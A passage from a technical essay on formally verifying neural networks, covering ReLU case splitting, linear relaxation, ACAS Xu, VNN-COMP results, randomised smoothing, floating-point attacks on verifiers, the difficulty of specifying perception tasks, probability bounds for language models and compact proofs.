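1. *If x1 ≥ x2*, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0. So y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 because x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0.
2. *If x1 < x2*, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1. So y = x2 − x1, which is at most 1 for the same reason.

Within each case the network is linear, and linear inequalities are easy to solve.

### Why splitting gets expensive

In this network, one sign determines the state of both ReLUs. In general, each ReLU may need its own split, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. Many of these cases are impossible because no input produces their combination of signs, but the verifier has to determine which.

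Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A solution to this problem is a counterexample, meaning an input that violates the property, and it can be checked by running the network on it. As with all NP-complete problems, solutions are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that any exists.

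The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false, and suppose the puzzle requires "a or b or not c". The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

gives 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it does not. For a puzzle with 100 such requirements, we can build a network that adds up 100 of these results. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total 100. (Extra ReLUs deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays below 100 could therefore solve any puzzle of this kind quickly.

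This result concerns the worst case, and practical networks are often easier to verify. The difficulty can also depend on how the network is written. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, because more of its ReLUs have inputs that can be either positive or negative.

### Straight lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU by straight lines that bound it from above and below. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. More generally, if z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

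αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the small network this gives

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2.

When we add these, x1 and x2 cancel and leave y ≤ 1. The lines prove the claim without splitting, because they keep the connection between the two ReLUs and their shared inputs.

The lines are not always enough to prove a true claim. For the same network, h1 − h2 ≤ x1 − x2 holds because the two sides are always equal. But when x1 = x2, the upper line allows h1 to be as large as 1/2 and the lower line allows h2 to be 0, so the lines cannot exclude h1 − h2 = 1/2. If the proof treats x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 as separate cases, both ReLUs are exactly linear in each case and the proof succeeds.

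Branch and bound combines the two ideas.

1. Use the lines to bound the output over the whole region. If the bound establishes the claim, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for a real counterexample, and stop if there is one.
3. If neither step settles the claim, choose a ReLU whose input could have either sign, or cut the input region in half. Then repeat the procedure for each of the two parts.

One successful bound can prove the property for a very large number of sign combinations at once. Each split also tightens the bounds, which may fix the signs of other ReLUs. The number of splits can still grow as 2^n in the worst case, but it is often far smaller.

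Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again used this combination and ran it on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes α to make the bounds as tight as it can.

### Collision avoidance in 2017

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern that it needed too much memory for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

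Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Earlier verifiers had worked only on networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier called Reluplex that extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. Reluplex repairs these violations one by one and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

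One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the team tested it on. The proofs took 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network.

Another property, which concerned only one network, applied when the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was "weak left". The network should then repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown the same fault, and the plan was to retrain the network.

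A third result exposed a fault in the specification. The property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may rank a turn above "clear of conflict" even when the other aircraft is far away.

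The ten properties required 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. One proof, that a network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, took 50 hours. The 2026 competition had 186 checks because it tested the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three tools proved or refuted the property in every check within the limit of 116 seconds per check.

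### Local robustness

A change to a picture that is too small for people to notice can make a network change its answer. Much of the research on verification therefore concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

The expression ‖x − x′‖∞ means the largest difference between any number in x and the corresponding number in x′. In a picture whose colour values run from 0 to 255, a distance of 2 lets every value change by up to 2. Researchers usually scale the values to between 0 and 1 and write this distance as 2/255.

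Local robustness is a very partial specification, and it may not be the property that matters. For example, a network that gives every picture the same label is robust everywhere. The definition also applies to only one input at a time, so a proof of robustness for one picture of a cat doesn't establish robustness for a different picture.

Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At another, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. A larger δ widens the region around the input and leaves more ReLUs undecided, so Reluplex has more of them to split into cases.

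Global robustness requires that any two inputs that are close together produce similar outputs. To check it, a verifier runs two copies of the network side by side, much as provers compare two runs of a program to check that it does not leak secret data. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the verifier can no longer limit its search to a small region of inputs. Katz and colleagues were able to check global robustness only for small networks.

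### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a weaker guarantee for networks that are too large for exact verification. It turns a network f into a new classifier g. To label a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose the noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and f gives a noisy copy the label "cat" with probability p, where p > 1/2. A theorem then guarantees that g's label stays "cat" for every picture closer than

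σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The theorem is exact, but p is unknown and must be estimated. Suppose f is given 1,000 noisy copies and labels all of them as cats. If p were below 0.993, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand, so we can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, g is then robust up to a distance of about 0.62. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each, this covers every change of up to 2/255 per value, because the Euclidean size of such a change is at most about 0.43. It does not cover every change of up to 8/255 per value, because the size can then reach 1.74.

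With smoothing, up to about one certificate in a thousand may be wrong at this level of confidence, whereas an exact proof has no such error rate. A user who wants fewer errors has to take more samples or accept a smaller distance. The guarantee also applies to g, not f, so the user has to run the noisy version, which is slower and may be less accurate. The advantage is that the method only needs to run f, without examining its internals, so the size and type of the network hardly matter.

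Some verifiers now offer probabilistic guarantees as well as proofs. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, computes exact or approximate sets of a network's outputs. It also has a sampling method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique. This method gives only probabilistic guarantees, but NNV's developers say it scales better to large networks.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 report lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 claims to settle. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on six benchmarks show how much their difficulty varies.

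| Networks | Weights and biases | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity, expected ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | The vehicle appears at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
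| Image classifiers with a short time limit | 575,000–1.1 million | Robustness | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | Not stated | Robustness | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The difficulty of proving a claim depends on how many inputs vary as well as on the network's size. The networks that generate pictures have up to 68 million weights and biases, but only five of their inputs vary, so the region is easy to cut into pieces. A CIFAR-100 picture, by comparison, has 3,072 inputs. Claims can also cover a system's whole range of states rather than only a small region around one input. One benchmark has 12 such claims about the safety of control systems, of which α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six. The networks in that benchmark are small, with at most about 4,000 weights and biases.

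The 94 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of claims. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, concern two tiny sentence classifiers, which raises the figure. The CIFAR-100 benchmark lowers it by excluding pictures that a simple method could already verify.

The last benchmark in the table comes with a fairer measure. Its proposer trained six classifiers with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of its pictures correctly, and the verifier proved it both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 on 66.0 per cent. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the proved share fell to 60.3 per cent, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent. For changes of 8/255, the narrower type of network was correct on 57.2 per cent and provably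 robust on 35.5 per cent. Even when networks are trained to be verifiable, the verifier leaves many pictures without a proof, and the networks make many more mistakes at 8/255.

Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code. It settled 3,108 claims, and the report records no wrong answers from it in the regular track.

### Transformers

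Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they use exponentials and multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Neither operation is made of a few linear pieces, so a split does not make it exactly linear, and the verifier has to bound a curved function.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark with two transformers that classify pictures. The team deliberately kept the transformers small, with two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 weights and biases, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The transformers label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. The benchmark's 200 claims are about robustness to changes of 1/255. The team left out pictures for which a simple verifier had found a proof or an attack had found a counterexample.

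According to the competition's totals, α,β-CROWN left 209 claims unsettled in the regular track, 91 of them in the benchmarks listed in the table. At most 118 of the 200 claims were therefore unsettled, so the tool settled at least 82. Some of the image-generating networks also contain transformers, and there it settled 20 of the 21 claims. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to make the approximations for transformers more precise. But large language models have billions of weights, more than 10,000 times as many as the two networks in the benchmark.

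The sentence classifiers avoid verifying a transformer at all. One of them has to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human.

1. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
2. The researchers generate rewordings of a question and convert these in the same way.
3. They take the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists.
4. A verifier tries to prove that a small network with 128 ReLUs gives the right label to every point in the box.

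The proof covers infinitely many points but applies only to the small network. A rewording that nobody generated may produce numbers outside the box, in which case the proof does not cover it.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers. Computers store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Computers also round after every operation, so the final result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

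*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes a three-step attack that uses floating-point errors to break proofs of robustness. The attack targets MIPVerify, a verifier meant to settle every claim exactly, given enough time.

1. They darkened a picture gradually until the verifier only just claimed that the network was robust there. If the picture was darker by one part in ten million, the verifier no longer made the claim.
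2. They used the verifier to find the picture within the permitted distance that came closest to getting a different label.
3. They added tiny random changes to that picture, always staying within the permitted distance, until rounding tipped the running network over to another label.

One experiment tested 32 pictures from each of two datasets on five versions of the code that runs the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an altered picture that the network labelled differently from the original, although the verifier had reported that none existed. Of those 82 cases, 32 came from the fastest method on graphics processors, which is also the least precise in its rounding. All five versions used the same weights, so whether the verifier's result held depended on the code that ran the network.

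These failures require an input almost exactly on the boundary, which rarely occurs by accident, so they matter when an attacker chooses the inputs. CROWN, a verifier that uses straight-line bounds and may fail to prove a true claim, was less prone to them. It verified 29 of the 32 original pictures in one dataset but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds left a margin larger than the errors.

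That margin is not a guarantee. Jia and Rinard also built a network in which one ReLU should always return exactly 0, with its bias set at the limit for this to hold. The final label depended on whether that ReLU's output exceeded 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network as robust, but rounding errors could switch the ReLU on, and they found counterexamples for all five versions of the code. A network's supplier could hide a weakness like this from a customer and rescale the output so that the scores look normal.

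Jia and Rinard reject the approach of verifying a slightly larger distance, such as 0.1, and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the rounding error is smaller than the difference. They suggest methods that would work in principle.

| Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic in both the verifier and the network | Probably too slow, and deep-learning libraries do not offer it |
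| Bounds that always round outwards | They must match the particular code that runs the network |
| Weights and values restricted to coarse steps, so that rounding cannot change the result | Researchers know less about training and verifying such networks |

Some developers have since adopted the second remedy. The makers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say its bounds account for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

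Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the specified region, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against a tool that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also involves rounding, and that many verification algorithms still assume real numbers.

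Two benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. One encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. The other contains hidden counterexamples that common attacks are unlikely to find, so a tool that claims a proof there is wrong. Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that counted as incorrect, NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. These include missing or invalid counterexamples, and ordinary bugs may explain many of them. The tool that came last had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples.

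A wrong counterexample is easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on it. When a tool reports that it has proved a property, the organisers normally have nothing to check unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the longer term, they want to require each tool to output its proof, which a small proof checker could then check, as with proofs about ordinary programs. But a proof based on real-number arithmetic would still not cover the rounding in the code that runs the network.

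## Why a verified network can still fail at its task

A verifier can prove that a network gives the same label to every picture close to one photograph of a pedestrian, but not that the label is right, because nobody has written down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked how one could specify the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues later called it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a task that imitates human perception.

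The argument runs as follows.

1. To prove that a program does its task, we need a specification that settles which outputs are right without using the program's own answers as the standard.
2. People train networks on examples largely because nobody can write such a specification for the task.
3. Nobody can therefore prove that the network does its task, only that it meets some substitute requirement.

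The first premise is hard to deny. If a network's own answers set the standard, every network passes, just as any program meets a specification copied from its own code. A list of labelled pictures is independent of the network, but it covers only those pictures, so a program that just stored the list would satisfy it.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, defend the second premise with the example of stop signs. If somebody could describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, they argue, a programmer could turn that description into a detector, and machine learning would be unnecessary. But a specification does not always yield a usable program. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, but knowing them isn't enough to write a program that plays well. And the developers of ACAS Xu trained networks to replace a table of advice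 they already had. So the second premise holds for perception, but not for every trained network. Even for perception, it rests on the failure of past attempts, not on a proof that future ones must fail.

This differs from the problem with PDF readers, where the parties disagreed about what a reader should do with a damaged file. Nearly everyone agrees that a given photograph shows a pedestrian, so people can test a network on pictures they have labelled. But they cannot write a formula for the general claim that a proof would need.

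### Local robustness as a substitute

A verifier can prove that a network is locally robust around an input that the network labels wrongly. If the network labels a picture of a pedestrian as a lamp post, the verifier may prove that the network gives the same label to every slightly altered version of that picture.

Researchers can avoid this by starting from pictures that a person has labelled and requiring the network to give that label to every picture in the region. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this approach "data as specification". The approach assumes that no picture in the region should have a different label, which is false if the region is large enough.

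Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits so that people would read them differently. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. In other cases, they could change every pixel, but only by a limited amount. An alteration counted as successful if more than 70 per cent of the human judges agreed on a new label.

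| Largest change to any pixel | Made by | Alterations that changed people's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

They then tested a verified network on the altered digits. For 87 per cent of the ordinary test digits, the network provably gave the right label under every change of up to 0.4. On the altered digits, it agreed with people in 60 per cent of cases when a program had made the changes and in 12 per cent when a person had. The proofs were sound, but the network was wrong because it kept its labels, as proved, when the changes had led people to label the digits differently.

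A limit of 0.4 allows very large changes. At 0.5, every picture could be turned into the same uniform grey, so a network that was robust at both a 3 and a 5 would have to give them the same label. Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits because nobody had achieved robustness to such large changes on any other vision task. For photographs, verifiers typically work with limits such as 2/255, and changes that small hardly ever alter what a person sees. The objection therefore has little force against today's proofs about photographs, but it would gain force if researchers proved robustness to larger changes.

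The underlying problem is how to measure the distance between pictures. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with random noise added. Both changes have the same total size, but the bird is still easy to see in the noisy version. A perfect measure would always place a picture closer to pictures with the same correct label than to pictures with a different one. Anyone who had such a measure could classify every new picture correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and using the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a perfect measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Defining a robustness region of exactly the right shape therefore requires the specification that was missing.

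### How much a certified region covers

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With a radius of 8/255, a certified region includes at most 16/255 of the range of each value, so its share of all possible pictures is at most

(16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3694.

Even a million such regions would cover no more than 10^−3688 of the space.

These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because almost all of the space consists of pictures that look like static, which nobody needs a network to label. The regions only need to cover the pictures that a camera will take.

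Verified regions mostly don't cover the new pictures a network receives. Suppose a network has been verified on a photograph of a pedestrian, within a region of radius 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255. In a second photograph taken a moment later, the edge of the pedestrian's dark coat has moved across a pale wall, and some pixels have changed by 100 or more. One such pixel is enough to put the second photograph outside the region. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* reports that verified regions are too tight to cover the pictures in a test set. A user could run the verifier again on each new picture, but a successful proof would still show only that the network's answer is stable near that picture.

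The same paper proposes defining regions by what happens inside the network. Its method looks for ReLUs that are usually on, or usually off, for pictures of one class. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with this activation pattern gets that class's label. On handwritten digits, the patterns covered 84 per cent of the data. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes "data as specification" as extremely overfitted. It looks for patterns that fix as few ReLUs as possible, because these can cover much larger regions.

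It also overstates the result by describing any input with a verified pattern as provably belonging to the class. The pattern comes from the network, so this approach lacks the independence that the first premise requires. If a lamp post produces the pattern for pedestrians, the theorem guarantees that the network will classify it as a pedestrian.

### Weights have no contracts

Lacking a full specification is less of a problem for ordinary code. Nobody can specify a whole browser, but its programmers can give each module a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition, and prove separately that each module meets its contract. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes this as a promising way to build AI systems, because guarantees about the components would combine into a guarantee about the whole. A trained network can be one component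 of such a system, but its internal parts have no contracts because nobody decided what each ReLU should compute.

The names, comments and tests in code also give evidence of what its programmers wanted. Dubray could audit his café's payment software because the comments described a purpose that the code failed to achieve, but a network's weights have no comments to check them against.

A third difference is in repairs. If withdraw, the function that computes a bank balance, mishandles requests for more than the balance, a programmer can correct the branch that handles those requests without changing the other. We can compare this with the small network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), for which we proved y ≤ 1.

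Suppose further training changes the weight of x1 in the first ReLU from 1 to 1.1. This alters y for every input where x1 is the larger number. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, y is now 1.1, so the theorem is false. Retraining a real network can change all its weights, and every earlier proof then applies only to the old network. Seshia and colleagues note that verifiers must allow for future changes in a system that keeps learning, or verify it again as it changes. Methods such as *SpecRepair* (2021) use counterexamples to guide the repair of a network, but they can find counterexamples only to properties that somebody has stated.

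Losing a proof to retraining is a smaller problem than this comparison may suggest. A change to the seL4 kernel may require an expert to revise its proofs, but a network verifier needs no human help, so its user can run it again on the new weights. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, this is a minor nuisance, because the best tools need less than two minutes per claim. Networks also lack contracts and readable intent, which is the more serious difference because running the verifier again does not supply a specification.

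### Rules that experts already know

One reply is that experts often know something about the right answers, even if they can't specify them completely. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a network that approves loans. If one applicant earns more than another and they are otherwise alike, the network should not refuse the first and accept the second. This property is called monotonicity:

if x₁ ≤ x₂, then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂),

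where ≤ on the left orders applicants by income, with everything else equal, and ≤ on the right ranks acceptance above refusal. Like global robustness, it compares two runs of the network, so a verifier can check it in the same way.

*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) extracts such rules automatically from older programs. Its examples are networks that choose the quality of a video stream and networks that decide how fast a computer should send data. Experts already trusted hand-written algorithms for both tasks. The method records how several of these algorithms behave, groups similar behaviour, and turns what they have in common into a specification. Checking trained networks against these specifications revealed previously unknown weaknesses.

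This result weakens the second premise for tasks that people used to program by hand. The rules are still partial specifications, since a network that refuses every loan is monotonic. Rules taken from older algorithms may also exclude improvements, because people train the new network in the hope that it will do better than those algorithms.

### What people can still recognise

For perception, people can at least measure a requirement that they cannot define. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to a picture should not affect a network's decision if it does not affect a person's. They showed altered pictures to about 2,000 people and asked whether each contained a car. The eight kinds of alteration included frost, blur, brightness and noise.

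They scored each alteration from 0, for no visible damage, towards 1, using an existing measure of picture quality that tracks human opinion. They then estimated from people's answers how high the score could go before people began to do worse. For frost, the limit was 0.84, far beyond the barely visible changes that local robustness covers. This gave them two kinds of requirement.

- *Correctness.* Within the limit, the network should be right as often as it is on the original pictures.
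- *Consistency.* Within a similar limit, it should keep its own labels as reliably as the requirement demands, whether or not they are right.

Only the first kind needs pictures that somebody has labelled.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some came close to meeting the consistency requirements. This does not show that all 13 violated the requirements. ResNet50, a well-known image classifier, was only 0.45 percentage points less accurate on noisy pictures than on the originals, with a standard error of 0.61 points. It failed because passing the test requires strong evidence that there is no loss at all. A network that did exactly as well on both sets of pictures would also fail about 19 times out of 20.

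The experiment weakens the second premise, because it produced a precise requirement for a perceptual task without anyone defining a car. But the requirement concerns averages over a population of pictures. Hu and colleagues had no mathematical description of that population, so they could check the requirement only by sampling. The limits also apply only to the kind of pictures used in the experiment. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller, blurrier pictures.

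### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues suggest training the missing part of the specification. Suppose a network f steers a car using pictures from its camera, and it should slow down whenever a stop sign appears. A second network g learns only to recognise stop signs. The property is then

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can treat f and g as one larger network and look for a picture that breaks the rule. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on top of an existing verifier and used it on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits. The prototype proved several properties of this kind and found informative counterexamples to others.

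The second premise is also somewhat weaker here, because it may be possible to train a specification that nobody can write. But g can be wrong, and the theorem does not cover a stop sign that g misses. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose g misses 1 per cent of the stop signs on a city's roads, and somebody proves the rule for every picture. Then f fails to slow down for at most 1 per cent of those signs. This is a guarantee about the task, but the 1 per cent comes from tests, and the same tests could have measured f directly. The proof becomes more useful when people can reuse g. Xie and colleagues imagine a regulator publishing a carefully tested g that many manufacturers could verify their networks against.

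The rule must also hold for pictures of pure static, where g may output "yes" for no good reason. Such counterexamples have little value. Another trained network could restrict the claim to realistic pictures, but then the proof would also depend on that network's classifications.

### Specifying the whole car

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggested that a car's perceptual component may not need a specification, because people care about what the car does. For example, an emergency braking system must keep the car more than some minimum distance from every obstacle whenever the car is moving. This requirement is easy to write in temporal logic without referring to pixels or pedestrians.

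It also allows many mistakes by the network. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it must stop at least 5 metres from a stationary obstacle, it must begin to brake at least 30 metres away. If the obstacle comes into view at 60 metres, the network can miss it for almost a second and a half without breaking the requirement. The network can also mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, as long as the car brakes. More generally, Seshia and colleagues argue that not all misclassifications are equally important.

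According to this reply, both premises are true but the conclusion does not follow, because the task that matters is the car's, and that task has a specification. The reply is most convincing when the network receives measurements instead of pictures, as in the small control systems from the 2026 competition.

With a camera, the requirement refers to the car's real distance from real obstacles. Proving it requires assuming that the network detects every obstacle before the car is within 30 metres of it, which is again a claim about which pictures show an obstacle. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the perceptual requirement has moved from the specification into the domain knowledge. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from the requirement for the whole car, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.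 Still, assuming that the network detects every obstacle before it is 30 metres away is weaker than assuming that it labels every picture correctly, and weaker assumptions are easier to test.

### Language models

With language models, people often cannot write down the right answer and also disagree about what it is. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. It lists other work that has made particular requirements precise enough to measure, including robustness to small changes in a prompt, comprehension of facts, bias, risks in long conversations, and an agent's choice of tools. Those methods sample the model's behaviour and give statistical guarantees.

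BEAVER is a verifier that handles one prompt at a time. It computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response passes an oracle, a fixed test that accepts or rejects a complete response. The model generates text in small units called tokens, and at each position it computes the probability of every possible next token.

1. BEAVER starts with the empty response, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
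2. It picks the most probable unresolved text. If the text is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every continuation.
3. If the text is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it.
4. BEAVER repeats this until it has resolved enough of the probability.

Suppose the accepted responses have a total probability of 0.70, the rejected ones have a total of 0.12, and the rest are unresolved. The probability of an acceptable response then lies between 0.70 and 0.88. If the user demands at least 0.90, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky. To certify a prompt as safe, BEAVER would need accepted responses with a total probability of at least 0.90. Finding them can take a very long time, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

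Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER certified prompts as risky, finding up to 7.6 times as many as a sound sampling-based method with the same budget. They also placed each request inside many random hostile contexts. At least 42 per cent of these contexts were risky for every model on every task, with 95 per cent confidence.

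These results show that a model's size does not rule out exact claims about it. But the claims are only as reliable as the oracle, which may be a search for certain strings, a program that scans code for known flaws, or another trained model. If the oracle is a trained model, the specification is again a second network and has the same weakness as a trained stop sign detector. A response that reveals a secret in a form the oracle does not detect counts as acceptable.

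### Compact proofs

Researchers have also studied whether understanding how a network works makes it easier to prove things about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a task with a perfect specification so that they could study this question on its own. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

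Examining the weights revealed what the networks had learned. A transformer assigns some amount of attention to each number in its input. In these networks, attention grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and the network then copied the numbers it attended to. Given 3, 50, 49 and 12, for instance, it gives about 77 per cent of its attention to the 50 and almost all the rest to the 49, so it outputs 50.

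Each proof includes a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. It also includes a record of that calculation for one set of weights. The record is by far the longer part, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared 102 ways of doing the calculation.

| Proof | What it uses | Proved accuracy (average) | Operations |
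|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the network | 99.92% | 2^47, about 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 95.31% | 2^25, about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also the way attention grows with size | 70.2% | 2^21, about 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds | The same | 34.9% | 2^21, about 2 million |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64^4 inputs, nearly 17 million. The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that the network is right on a list of four numbers, it only has to check simpler lists that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

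The sub-cubic proofs save more work by using a separate worst case for each of several parts of the network. Suppose one part contributes 10 for some inputs and −10 for others, while a second part contributes the opposite, give or take 1. The total never falls below −1, but the separate minimums are −10 and −11, which give a bound of −21. Moving the second part's average for each group of inputs into the first part changes the minimums to 0 and −1, which makes the bound exact. A trick of this kind accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

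Gross and colleagues measured understanding by how many numbers a proof uses from the weights without explaining them. The brute-force proof uses about 2^30 such numbers and the cubic proof about 2^14. Across their strategies, shorter proofs tended to use more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because it comes from one toy task and from proofs they designed themselves.

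They also ran into an obstacle that may be worse for larger networks. An explanation never accounts for the weights perfectly, and it leaves small errors that look like noise. These errors largely cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't show why must allow for them adding up in the worst possible way. When the team simplified each table of weights separately, the proved limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound on accuracy became worthless.

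Compact proofs show that a network's weights, like ordinary code, can contain a plan that people can read, and that reading it can replace trillions of operations. Unlike local robustness, the result covers every possible input. But compact proofs do not supply a missing specification.

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

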